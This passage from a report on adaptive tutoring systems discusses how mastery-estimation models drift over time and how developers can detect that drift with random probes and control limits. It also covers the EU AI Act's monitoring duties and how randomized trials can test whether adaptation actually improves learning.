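| SAKT, using individual exercises | 12,400,658 | 0.92 | −0.049 |

Both versions of SAKT, the attention model, start with a much higher AUC than BKT, but by these lines they fall level with it after about two years. The pattern is similar for log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions. The exercise version of SAKT starts with the lowest loss, but its loss rises above BKT's in under two years. This rise matters more for mastery decisions than the fall in AUC.

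Lee and colleagues suspect that attention causes the decline, because it picks up long-range patterns that change when schools reorder their lessons. The number of parameters alone doesn't explain the results, since deep knowledge tracing has more parameters than the skill version of SAKT but declined more slowly. But the study included only one attention design, so the attention explanation remains a guess. The researchers suggest refitting complex models every two to three years. That seems too infrequent for the exercise version of SAKT, which lost the most in its first year.

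There are other reasons to be cautious about this study. The results section gives BKT's total AUC loss as about 0.03, but the discussion says every model lost at least 0.05. BKT's starting AUC is also far higher than Meng and colleagues found on ASSISTments data. Only one pair of school years is four years apart, so the apparent levelling-off of BKT's decline could reflect those particular years. The study measured predictions of the next answer, not mastery labels, and its design can't identify what changed.

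The earlier ASSISTments study tested only BKT and found that a sudden change had smaller effects. Lee and colleagues split the data at 12 March 2020, when the pandemic moved lessons online. On data from after that date, basic BKT had an AUC of 0.749 when trained on later data and 0.727 when trained on earlier data. The loss was larger on data from before that date, where AUC fell from 0.732 when trained on earlier data to 0.697 when trained on later data. They also tested older models on the 2021–22 school year. AUC was 0.734 for a one-year-old model, 0.714 for a two-year-old model and 0.678 for a three-year-old model, although the oldest was trained on data from only 4,425 students.

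Accuracy can also recover without any repair. *Agent or Human?* (2026) gives an example from software, a detector that tries to tell code changes written by AI agents from those written by people. Its AUC for one agent, Copilot, fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026 and was back at 0.78 by August, although nobody had updated it. Detectors trained on more recent data dipped in the same months, so the dip was due to something about those months rather than the detector's age. A developer who had installed a new version in May would probably have credited that version with the recovery.

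### Detectors of gaming and copying

BKT needs only ordinary logs for a refit. A detector of gaming the system needs people to label new examples, so developers rarely refit it. Levin, Baker and colleagues, in *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*, tested how such detectors hold up over 16 years. They had 18,737 labelled clips from the 2005 version of MATHia, and labelled 594 clips from 2021. The AUCs were:

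| Detector | 2005 data only | Trained on 2005, tested on 2021 | 2021 data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.763 | 0.333 | 0.921 |
| Neural network | 0.649 | 0.398 | 0.879 |
| Random forest | 0.784 | 0.509 | 0.929 |
| Decision tree | 0.736 | 0.716 | 0.738 |

Random forest and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees, beat the single tree within each period but failed across the gap between periods. An AUC of 0.333 is worse than guessing, because the detector usually rates a student who is working honestly as more likely to be gaming than one who is. Only 31 of the 2021 clips showed gaming, so the single tree's 0.716 has a margin of error of about 0.1 either way.

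Changes to the software had altered the meaning of the logs. In 2005, asking for any hint on the first attempt counted as a wrong answer. By 2021, only the bottom-out hint did, and a right answer after the first hint earned full credit. MATHia had also added a delay of a few seconds between hints, and its designers had revised the list of common mistakes that trigger feedback. The old XGBoost detector relied heavily on right answers, hints and types of error. Levin and colleagues can't tell which change hurt its performance, and suggest labelling clips just before and just after each redesign. At a gaming rate of 5%, coders would have to read about 2,000 random clips to find 100 examples. They could notice a failure with less work by reading a few hundred clips that the detector flags and a few hundred that it doesn't.

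People can also adapt to a detector. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025) describes a program that looks for memorized template answers in a language test. Its detection rate jumped with each new version and then fell as test takers switched to other templates. Anyone watching only that rate would have wrongly concluded cheating was declining.

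### A scheme for probes

Prediction accuracy and detector flags both depend on logs that the tutor has shaped. Probes give more direct evidence of whether mastery labels are still right. A workable scheme has six rules:

1. Choose students at random each week, and for each of them choose a skill at random from those labelled mastered. If the tutor picks some skills more often because later units depend on them, record the probabilities and correct for them in the averages.
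2. Choose the delay since mastery at random as well, for example one day, one week, four weeks or twelve weeks. Probe each student only once on each skill, because answering a probe is also practice.
3. Use questions the student hasn't seen, with different wording as well as different numbers. Keep a core set of questions all year, so that a harder batch doesn't look like drift, and add new questions alongside it in case the old ones leak.
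4. Turn off hints, feedback and second tries. Ask some of the probes in supervised class time, since an unsupervised probe can measure the chatbot.
5. Keep the answer out of the student's grade, mastery estimate and next exercises. If it counted, students would have more reason to look for help.
6. Record skipped probes. If struggling students skip more often, the pass rate will be too high.

The ALEKS extra problem already works much like this. Because a failed probe doesn't reopen a skill, the tutor still needs scheduled reviews to help students who have gaps.

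### Reading the pass rate

Some students pass a probe by guessing and others fail it through a slip. If k is the share of students who know the skill, then

pass rate = k(1 − s) + (1 − k)g

and so

k = (pass rate − g) / (1 − s − g)

With guess and slip rates of 0.20, a 62% pass rate implies that the share of students who know the skill is k = 0.42 / 0.60, or 70%. Even if every student knew the skill, the expected pass rate would be only 80%, so it would be misleading to report the 62% as falling short of a mastery standard of, say, 95%.

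The result depends heavily on the slip rate. At a slip rate of 0.10, the same 62% pass rate means that 60% of students know the skill, and at 0.30 it means that 84% do. With 400 probes, the pass rate also has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, which becomes about 8 points in k. The tutor's own mastery rule can distort guess and slip rates from a refit. A developer can roughly estimate the guess rate by giving the same questions to students who haven't started the skill, and the slip rate by giving them to students who have done well on many unaided questions on it. Week-to-week changes in the pass rate are more reliable than k itself, provided the questions stay the same.

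A 62% pass rate could also mean that every student half knows the skill and has a 62% chance on each question. Asking some students two questions on the skill helps distinguish these cases. If 70% of students know it fully and the rest not at all, 46% will get both right and 22% will get both wrong. If everyone has the same 62% chance, the figures will be 38% and 14%. It would be sensible to respond to the first result by finding the 30% who lack the skill, and to the second by giving more practice.

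Several delays are necessary to separate students who never learned a skill from those who forgot it. Take two skills with the same pass rate after twelve weeks:

| Delay | Exponents: pass rate | Exponents: know the skill | Fractions: pass rate | Fractions: know the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 77% | 95% | 65% | 75% |
| One week | 71% | 85% | 64% | 73% |
| Four weeks | 65% | 75% | 63% | 72% |
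| Twelve weeks | 62% | 70% | 62% | 70% |

The tutor wrongly marked about 5% of students as having mastered exponents, and another 25% forgot the skill later and need review. For fractions, 25% lacked the skill a day after the tutor declared mastery, so the mastery rule or the evidence behind it needs repair. This method can't perfectly separate false labels from forgetting, because a student who forgets overnight looks like one who never learned, and later lessons may teach the skill to some who missed it.

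The mix of delays also has to stay constant. Suppose that early in the term, three quarters of the exponent probes come after one day and the rest after twelve weeks, and by the end the proportions have reversed. The overall pass rate would drop from 73% to 66% even though the rate at each delay stayed the same.

### How long a drop takes to show

To decide whether a low pass rate is more than chance, a developer can set limits at three standard errors from the usual rate. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the usual pass rate and n the number of probes. If p is 65% and the tutor asks 400 probes a week, one standard error is 2.4 points and the lower limit is 57.8%. A drop to 60% is inside the limits. Averaged over four weeks, the same drop falls outside them:

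| Probes in the average | Lower limit | Chance of an alarm if the true rate falls to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 400 (all students, one week) | 57.8% | 19% |
| 1,600 (all students, four weeks) | 61.4% | 88% |
| 40 (a small group, one week) | 42.4% | 1% |
| 800 (a small group, 20 weeks) | 59.9% | 49% |

With a rolling four-week average, the developer would typically see a sudden five-point drop in the third week, once three of the four weeks are low.

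A group with 40 probes a week needs about 20 weeks, or 800 probes, before a five-point drop reaches the alarm limit, and even then the chance of an alarm is only about half. Drift in such a group can easily go undetected for longer than a term, so a developer who waits for the alarm would be least likely to notice harm to the smallest groups. The most direct remedy is to probe those groups more often. At 200 probes a week, the same group would reach 800 probes in four weeks and 1,600 in eight. That may mean asking each student five questions a week instead of one, so it's best to reserve more frequent probing for groups where earlier checks found a problem.

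These limits assume that the answers are independent, which they rarely are. Students in a class share a teacher and a timetable, and they sometimes share answers. If 25 students in each class answer one probe each, and differences between classes account for 5% of the variation, 400 probes carry as much information as about 180 independent ones. The three-standard-error band widens from 7 points to nearly 11. A developer can check the width of the band by measuring how much the pass rate varied from week to week in a period when nothing seemed wrong.

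By contrast, testing many skills separately produces false alarms. Each check has about a 0.27% chance of one, so a course that checks 400 skills weekly would produce about one a week. A single alarm is a reason to look at that skill's exercises, and a second alarm on the same skill the following week is much stronger evidence of drift.

### What to track beside the probes

Probes are slow because there are few of them. Ordinary practice produces far more data, and changes there often show up within days. Each week, the developer should record:

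- how well predicted success rates match actual ones
- how many exercises students need to reach mastery
- what share of students get stuck
- what share advance

These figures need to be broken down by group as well, and the fairness metrics described earlier can go beside them.

None of these measures has a single meaning. If the model predicts 70% right answers and students get 76%, they may be better prepared than last year's students or may be getting more help. The combination with probes is more informative:

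| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Practice accuracy rises, exercises to mastery fall, and probes fall at every delay | Outside help | Compare supervised and unsupervised probes, and problems that students can and can't paste into a chatbot |
| Probes fall only at long delays | Forgetting | Compare students by the time since they last used the skill |
| Exercises to mastery and the share stuck rise, but probes hold steady | A weaker cohort or harder exercises | Compare both cohorts on the same pretest questions |
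| A few skills change on the same day | New content or a fault in the answer checker | Try the exercises and read the rejected answers |
| Most skills change on a release date | A model update | Compare with students still on the old version |
| Students beat the predictions in practice and on supervised probes | A better-prepared cohort, now getting too much practice | Test higher starting estimates |
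| One group's probes fall and the others hold steady | Content or conditions specific to that group | Look at the group's results skill by skill |

Automatic refitting can hide drift. If students copy answers and the tutor refits on them every week, predicted and actual success will soon match again while probe scores keep falling. To keep the drift visible, the developer can freeze a copy of an older model, log its predictions without using them, and track how far they diverge from students' answers.

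### When to pause, roll back or call in a person

A developer should set the triggers before the term starts and name someone with the authority to act on them. The amount of evidence needed before acting depends on how much harm a mistaken action would do.

A recent release is easy to roll back, so weak evidence is enough to justify doing so. For the first few weeks, a random half of students can stay on the old version. With 200 probes a week for each version, a five-point difference would take about eight weeks to reach three standard errors, which is too long to wait. A change in the share of students advancing can be detected much sooner. If that share is near 80%, 10,000 attempts at skills under each version are enough to detect a two-point difference. The developer can replay old logs before release to predict the share, then roll back after release if the real figure differs from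 the prediction by more than, for example, three points.

A pause suits problems limited to particular skills, such as an answer checker that starts rejecting correct answers. The tutor stops issuing mastery labels for those skills and stops automatic refits, so the model isn't fitted to faulty data. Students shouldn't have to wait for the repair. If the exercises are faulty, students can work on another skill. If the problem is false mastery, one more unaided question may be enough to let them continue. One week of probe results outside the limits would justify a pause if the practice data show the same problem.

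Slower or less clear changes need a human review. The trigger could be a four-week average outside the limits or, for a small group, a five-point fall that lasts eight weeks, even within the limits. The reviewer should work through the exercises, read a few dozen students' logs and talk to teachers, who may know that a class has changed textbooks or that students have started using a new app. The review needs to find the cause because rolling back the model won't help if, for example, students are using a chatbot.

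After any of these actions, the developer needs a comparison group to tell whether it worked, because accuracy sometimes recovers by itself, as the Copilot example shows.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Monitoring will become a legal duty for many adaptive tutors in the European Union on 2 December 2027 under the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), whose main requirements apply to uses of AI it classes as high-risk. The Act's high-risk list, reproduced in slides from Media and Learning (2026), includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, including "when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process" in educational institutions. A tutor that estimates mastery and uses it to choose a student's exercises fits that description closely. According to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page, such systems are classed as high-risk because they can shape a person's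 education and career.

Some tutors may fall outside it. The Act doesn't count software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote, so a plain three-in-a-row rule probably isn't covered. An app that families buy for use at home is less clear, because the wording refers to institutions. Listed systems that pose no significant risk can also be exempt, but not if they profile people, and an individual record of what a student knows looks a lot like profiling. A company that claims the exemption has to document its reasons before selling the product, according to the text of the Act in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a separate section on systems that evaluate learning outcomes.

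Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must deal with any loops that remain. It is less clear how this applies to a tutor that stays fixed during the term and is refitted each summer. Article 10 partly covers this case because it requires developers to examine training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, such as logs from a tutor that chose its own questions.

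Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written monitoring plan. A recital reproduced in AI Act Explorer gives systems that keep learning after release as one reason for this duty. The company must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Under Article 26, schools must follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, watch how it operates and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the company and the authorities and stop using it.

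The Act sets no pass rates, sample sizes or limits for a tutor. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, dropped the plan for a compulsory monitoring template, but the Commission must publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

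The amendment also postponed these duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. Article 72 is in a part of the Act that already applies, but the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, so in practice the monitoring duty begins then too. Another change makes it easier for companies and schools to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias when no other data would do. Strict conditions apply, including deleting the data afterwards.

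Many tutors now on sale won't have to comply in December 2027. The duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date, and the company can keep selling the unchanged product to new customers. A routine refit may or may not count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, which probably include many tutors for state schools, have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Until then, a school can get much of the same protection through a contract that requires the vendor to run probes, report the results by group and agree in advance what will trigger a rollback.

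## Testing whether the adaptation helps students learn

Students may learn no more from an adaptive tutor than from a fixed list of exercises, even if the tutor estimates mastery well, makes similar errors for every group and stays accurate all year. The estimates are useful only if they lead to better teaching than a simpler method would. Testing this requires comparing the tutor with the simpler method.

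### Why accurate prediction isn't enough

In *Your model is predictive*, González-Brenes and Huang constructed an example of a model that predicted well but was useless for teaching. They took logs from a middle-school math program and kept only the skills on which, according to the model, earlier right answers didn't raise the chance of later ones. The model therefore predicted the same success rate for a student however the practice went, which gives a tutor no basis for deciding when to stop the practice. Its AUC was still 0.85, because it had learned which skills were easy and which were hard.

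Judging designs by their predictions can also favor the less efficient one. The researchers mapped the same exercises to either 27 broad skills or 90 narrow ones. The narrow skills gave better predictions, with an AUC of 0.74 compared with 0.69. But when the researchers replayed a rule that stopped practice once the predicted chance of a right answer reached 60%, students needed 88 exercises with the narrow skills and 56 with the broad ones. Average success after stopping was 0.36 with the narrow skills and 0.41 with the broad ones. The broad map isn't necessarily better, since it could hide gaps that the narrow one would reveal, but choosing by AUC alone would have meant 58% more practice with no sign of a benefit.

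The available tests differ in cost and in what they can establish:

| Test | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated students | Whether the code works, and whether a teaching rule depends on one theory of learning | Whether real students learn more |
| Reuse of old logs | How a new rule would probably have done, where the old tutor sometimes made the same choices | The effect of choices the old tutor never made, or of a long series of choices |
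| Random comparison inside the tutor | The effect of one rule on later answers in the tutor | The effect on work outside the tutor |
| Randomized trial with an outside exam | The effect on what students can do without the tutor | Which part of the product caused it, unless the groups differ in only one part |

### Simulated students

Simulations are good at finding software faults. In *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students*, Zhang and MacLellan used 30 programs that learn fraction arithmetic from worked examples and feedback. A tutor without knowledge tracing gave each program 80 problems of each of three types. A rule requiring three right answers in a row would have stopped practice after 16 to 24 problems, depending on the type. Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) would have stopped it after fewer than five problems with default parameters, and after six or seven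 with fitted ones.

BKT looked efficient until the researchers checked how often the simulated students still made mistakes. They then found a bug that nobody had noticed in the two years that workshops had used the code. After each step, the code updated every skill belonging to that type of problem, including skills the student hadn't used. Adding fractions with different denominators involved eight skills. With the default parameters, two right answers raise a mastery estimate from 0.10 to 0.98, so a student who got the first two steps right would have received credit for all eight.

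The simulated students were a less reliable source of parameters. Learning rates fitted to their answers correlated at about 0.65 with rates fitted to real students' answers, but guess and slip rates showed no notable correlation.

A simulation provides much weaker evidence that a teaching rule works, because simulated students learn in whatever way their designer assumed. A rule derived from BKT will usually look good on students who learn as BKT assumes. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill proposed a safeguard in *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017). The developer fits several models of learning to past data, simulates every candidate rule under every model, and puts the results in a grid. With invented scores on a 16-point final test, it might look like this:

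| Teaching rule | Students learn suddenly (BKT) | Students improve gradually | Students forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Rule A, derived from BKT | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| Rule B | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A developer who simulated only BKT students would choose rule A, which does worse than the fixed order under the other two models. Rule B is the better candidate for a classroom test because it beats the fixed order under all three models.

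A rule can still fail when the models agree that it will work. The researchers later used the matrix to choose a rule for a fractions tutor. The models predicted that it would raise scores on a 16-point test by 0.31 to 2.23 points, and most predicted a gain of at least one point. In an experiment with 220 fourth- and fifth-graders, the new rule did not do significantly better than the simpler rule it was meant to replace. The students were quite different from those in the earlier data, and the new rule presented the problems in a very different order. Every model in the matrix had been fitted to the same kind of data, so they could all make the same error.

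### Reusing old logs

Old logs come from real students, but they record the results of the old tutor's choices. Importance weighting looks for students who happened to receive the choices that the new rule would have made. It counts each of them by

weight = (probability of the choices under the new rule) / (probability of the choices under the old tutor)

This extends the weighting described earlier for single answers to a series of decisions. The probability of a series is the product of the probabilities of its decisions.

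Suppose a tutor decides twice whether to move a student on or give extra practice. Each time, it moves students with strong records on 80% of the time and students with weak records on 20% of the time. A developer wants to know how students would do if the tutor always moved them on:

| Students' records | Number of students | Moved on both times | Weight of each | Weighted number | Final score |
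|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 64 | 1 / 0.64 = 1.56 | 100 | 90% |
| Weak | 100 | 4 | 1 / 0.04 = 25 | 100 | 40% |

The simple average for the 68 students who moved on both times is 87%, which is far too high because nearly all of them are strong. The weighted average is 65%, the correct figure for the whole class. But four students account for half the weight in that average. If one of them had scored 80% instead of 40%, the estimate would have risen by five points.

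The problem grows quickly with the number of decisions. Over 20 decisions, the tutor would have moved about 1% of strong students on every time (0.8²⁰), but only one weak student in 95 trillion (0.2²⁰). Even if the old tutor had tossed a coin at every decision, only about one student in a million would have received any particular series of 20 choices. A course has hundreds of decisions, so the estimate would depend on a few students with very large weights, or on none.

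The method works best for single decisions. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) used it in a tutor that chooses which help to give after a wrong answer. With data from a million students, they could assess 43,000 hints and other kinds of help.

Developers have also used old logs to choose rules for longer sequences, then tested those rules live. *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes choosing rules for ordering the concepts in a game and trying the best ones on 2,000 players. The adaptive rule beat both a random order and an expert's order, improving the researchers' measure of achievement by 32%. That measure came from the game itself, so it doesn't show how much the players would have remembered on a test.

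An average from old logs can also hide differences between students. Gao, Yang and Chi point out in *Get a Head Start* that different groups of students can do better under different teaching rules. But estimating results separately for each group leaves even fewer matching records for each estimate.

### Trials of whole tutors

In 2014, Pane and colleagues reported the largest trial of a mastery-based tutor, the Cognitive Tutor trial described earlier, which compared the tutor with schools' existing algebra courses. In its summary of earlier trials, *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 18,700 students in grades 9 to 12, with mixed results, and 6,800 in grades 6 to 8, with no significant effect.

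Even the high schools' gain in the second year, about 0.2 standard deviations, can't be credited to the mastery estimates, because Cognitive Tutor came with its own curriculum and teacher training, either of which could have raised scores. More recent trials of whole products have the same limitation. In the Dominican Republic, adaptive software that replaced two of seven weekly mathematics hours raised ninth-graders' scores by about 0.3 standard deviations in six months. Chung and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial in Belize with about 1,900 children aged 10 to 12, in which the adaptive product Doodle improved English scores but not mathematics scores. Such trials can help a school decide whether to buy a product, but they don't show whether a cheaper, non-adaptive version would have worked as well.

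### Trials of the adaptation alone

Chung and colleagues ran the most informative recent trial of adaptive selection. They randomly assigned students at ten Taipei high schools to one of two versions of a five-month Python course that ended in June 2025. Both versions had the same video lessons, problem pool and chatbot. One gave problems in a fixed order from easy to hard within each module, and the other chose the difficulty of each problem for the individual student.

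The adaptive version estimated a student's starting level, learning speed and highest attainable level in each module. It then simulated many possible series of problems and gave the student the first problem from the best series. Instead of BKT, it used a language model to assess how many of a student's attempts were serious and whether the student was asking the chatbot for explanations or just for answers. BKT wouldn't have worked well because beginners rarely write correct code on the first try, so almost every answer would have counted as wrong.

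Students then took a two-hour handwritten exam without any devices, and outside graders marked it. The results were:

| Students | Gain from adaptive selection, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Main sample | 0.150 | under 0.05 |
| Beginners | 0.215 | 0.012 |
| Students with some Python experience | 0.008 | 0.941 |
| Less selective schools | 0.173 | 0.045 |
| More selective schools | 0.039 | 0.752 |
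| Main sample plus final-year students | 0.114 | under 0.1 |

The main gain is 3.5 points on a 100-point exam, on which the fixed-order group averaged about 32. With the margin of error, the effect ranges from about 0.02 to 0.28 standard deviations, so it could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

The main sample included 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. As planned before the trial, the researchers excluded 94 students who had no exam score and 29 flagged for cheating. They also excluded 154 final-year students, because the adaptive selection had been running for only about half of those students' shortened course. The reason is sensible, but they hadn't registered this exclusion in advance, and the result is weaker when these students are included.

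The trial isolates adaptive selection from the chatbot and the lessons, but the two groups also differed in how hard their problems were. In the researchers' simulation, problems averaged 2.7 on a difficulty scale from 0 to 3 under the adaptive rule and 0.8 in the fixed order. Under the adaptive rule, fast and slow learners got problems of almost the same difficulty (2.76 and 2.68). The difference in difficulty between the two groups seems to have been smaller in the real course, but a fixed order with harder problems might have achieved some of the same gain.

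Chung and colleagues argue against this explanation using data from an earlier pilot, in which the tutor assigned difficulty at random. Harder problems had no significant effect in the pilot, and they seemed to help experienced students more than beginners, whereas beginners gained in the main trial. But the pilot analysis included only 28 students, and its margin of error was about ±0.7 standard deviations, far too wide to rule out an effect of 0.15.

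Both groups finished about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent more time on them and made more attempts. Statistically, this extra effort accounts for almost the whole gain. The adaptation may therefore have worked by keeping students interested rather than by saving them practice, the usual argument for mastery estimates.

The trial also can't show whether the language model's judgements helped, because no group had adaptive selection without them. The judgements considerably improved predictions of students' learning speed, raising the AUC from 63.7% to 72.4%, but in simulation the teaching rule's score rose only from 0.935 to 0.942. The trial therefore doesn't justify paying extra for such signals.

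Smaller trials leave the question open. *TutorLLM* (2025) compared a language-model tutor that used knowledge tracing with two other language-model set-ups. Average scores were 74.5, 72.8 and 72.0, and final exam scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.462). The reported statistics imply that this comparison included only about 30 scores. In a 2026 College Algebra experiment at a technical college, students did better when the tutor gradually removed problem steps as their estimated mastery rose than when it always showed every step. But showing steps only on request also worked better than always showing them, so the benefit didn't require a mastery estimate.

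Chung and colleagues list three earlier trials that compared adaptive selection with problems in ascending difficulty. The trials had 73, 92 and 212 students, and none found a significant difference. A trial needs about 1,400 students to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15, so these null results are weak evidence against an effect of that size. Chung and colleagues' own trial also had fewer than 1,400 students, and significant effects in trials that are too small tend to be overestimates. A second trial at least as large as theirs would be more useful than another improvement in AUC.

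### Designing a course-long trial

The comparison group should get the same exercises, explanations, hints and chatbot, with only the mastery-based decisions removed. The obvious replacement for those decisions is a fixed order with a fixed number of exercises per skill. A third group could use a simple rule, such as moving on after three right answers in a row, which would show whether a complicated model helps students enough to justify using it.

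To avoid unequal difficulty, the tutor could give each student in another group the series of exercises it had chosen for a different, randomly selected student. The two groups would then get the same mix of exercises, and only the match between student and exercise would differ. If both groups did equally well, the benefit would come from the mix.

The trial can assign versions of the tutor to classes, students or skills:

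| Assignment | Advantage | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| By class | Includes effects on the teacher's pace and on how classmates work together | Whether the tutor or the teacher made the difference, if there are few classes |
| By student | Compares students who have the same teacher | Effects that spread when classmates help each other or teachers adjust lessons for everyone |
| By skill | Compares each student's results under both versions, so it needs fewer students | Effects on the whole course, such as lost time, boredom and quitting |

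Assigning by skill can also lead to the wrong conclusion when skills depend on each other. Suppose a student learns equivalent fractions with adaptive practice, moves on too early, and then learns to add fractions in a fixed order. The student's trouble with addition would count against the fixed order. Assigning whole units that don't depend on each other reduces this problem.

Assigning whole classes is usually best for measuring a course-long result, but it takes a large trial. If each class has 25 students and differences between classes account for 10% of the variation in scores, detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations takes about 190 classes, or 4,750 students, compared with about 1,400 students if they are assigned individually. A pretest that explained half of the variation, both within and between classes, would reduce the number of classes to about 95. With fewer classes,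 assigning individual students is more practical, as in Taipei.

Someone outside the company should write the final exam, and the tutor's developers shouldn't see it beforehand. Otherwise they might, even unintentionally, write exercises that resemble its questions. The exam should use unfamiliar wording and include some problems that combine several skills. Students should take it without the tutor, because practice scores can rise while unaided scores fall, as in the Turkish GPT-4 trial. A shorter exam a few months later would show whether the gains last.

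The plan should define the weakest starters before the trial begins, for example as the lowest quarter on the pretest. A trial of 1,400 individually assigned students would have only about 350 in that quarter, enough to detect an effect of 0.30 but not 0.15. The analysts also need to test whether the effect differs between weak and strong starters, because a significant result in one group but not the other doesn't show that it does. In Taipei, beginners gained 0.215 and experienced students almost nothing, but the test of the difference between them gave a p-value of 0.066, so the evidence that beginners benefit more is only suggestive.

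Everyone assigned to a version should take the exam, including students who stopped using it. Otherwise a product that drove weak students away would seem to raise scores. The same selection effect can make a stricter threshold look better. In Taipei, 26.2% of the adaptive group and 26.7% of the other group were excluded. The similar shares are reassuring, but different kinds of students could still have left each group.

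The main analysis should also include students who hardly use the product. If the adaptation raises scores by 0.15 among the half of students who use it and does nothing for the rest, the average effect is 0.075, which is what a school buying it for everyone would get. Comparing heavy users with light users would exaggerate the benefit, since heavy users are often already more motivated.

### Slow trials and changing products

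Developers object that trials take too long. By the time a trial ends, the version it tested may no longer be on sale. Chung and colleagues recruited schools in fall 2024, held the exam in June 2025 and published their results in August 2026, and products rarely stay the same for that long. Fancsali and colleagues report that MATHia's designers keep revising old lessons and adding new ones. *Statistical Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) treats such change as normal for systems that learn which actions work best. These systems learn while people use them, and then their developers analyze the data and release a new version.

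Tutors can run small randomized comparisons all the time, testing every important change while most students keep the current version. ALEKS tested two mastery rules this way by randomizing a small share of attempts. Chung and colleagues list a comparison by Schmucker's team with 27,268 learners in an online biology class, in which choosing hints based on earlier results led to more correct answers than choosing them at random. Randomly timed probes can then show whether such a gain lasts.

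Running many continuous comparisons produces false alarms, just as weekly checks of many skills do. The developer's choice of measure also affects which version wins, because a hint that almost gives away the answer will raise accuracy on the next try without teaching much. In *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, Bassen, Balaji and colleagues looked at learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout together, which makes it harder for a version to win on one measure by doing badly on another.

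Many small improvements inside the tutor may also add up to no gain on an outside exam. A company could check this by keeping a random 5% of classes on a fixed, non-adaptive version each year. If it served 2,000 classes, it could give the same outside exam to the 100 classes on the fixed version and to 100 of the others. This comparison would be larger than the 95-class trial described above and would measure the current product every year. Schools would have to agree to take part, because some students would get a version that may be worse, and the company should end the arrangement once the adaptive version has a clear and lasting advantage.
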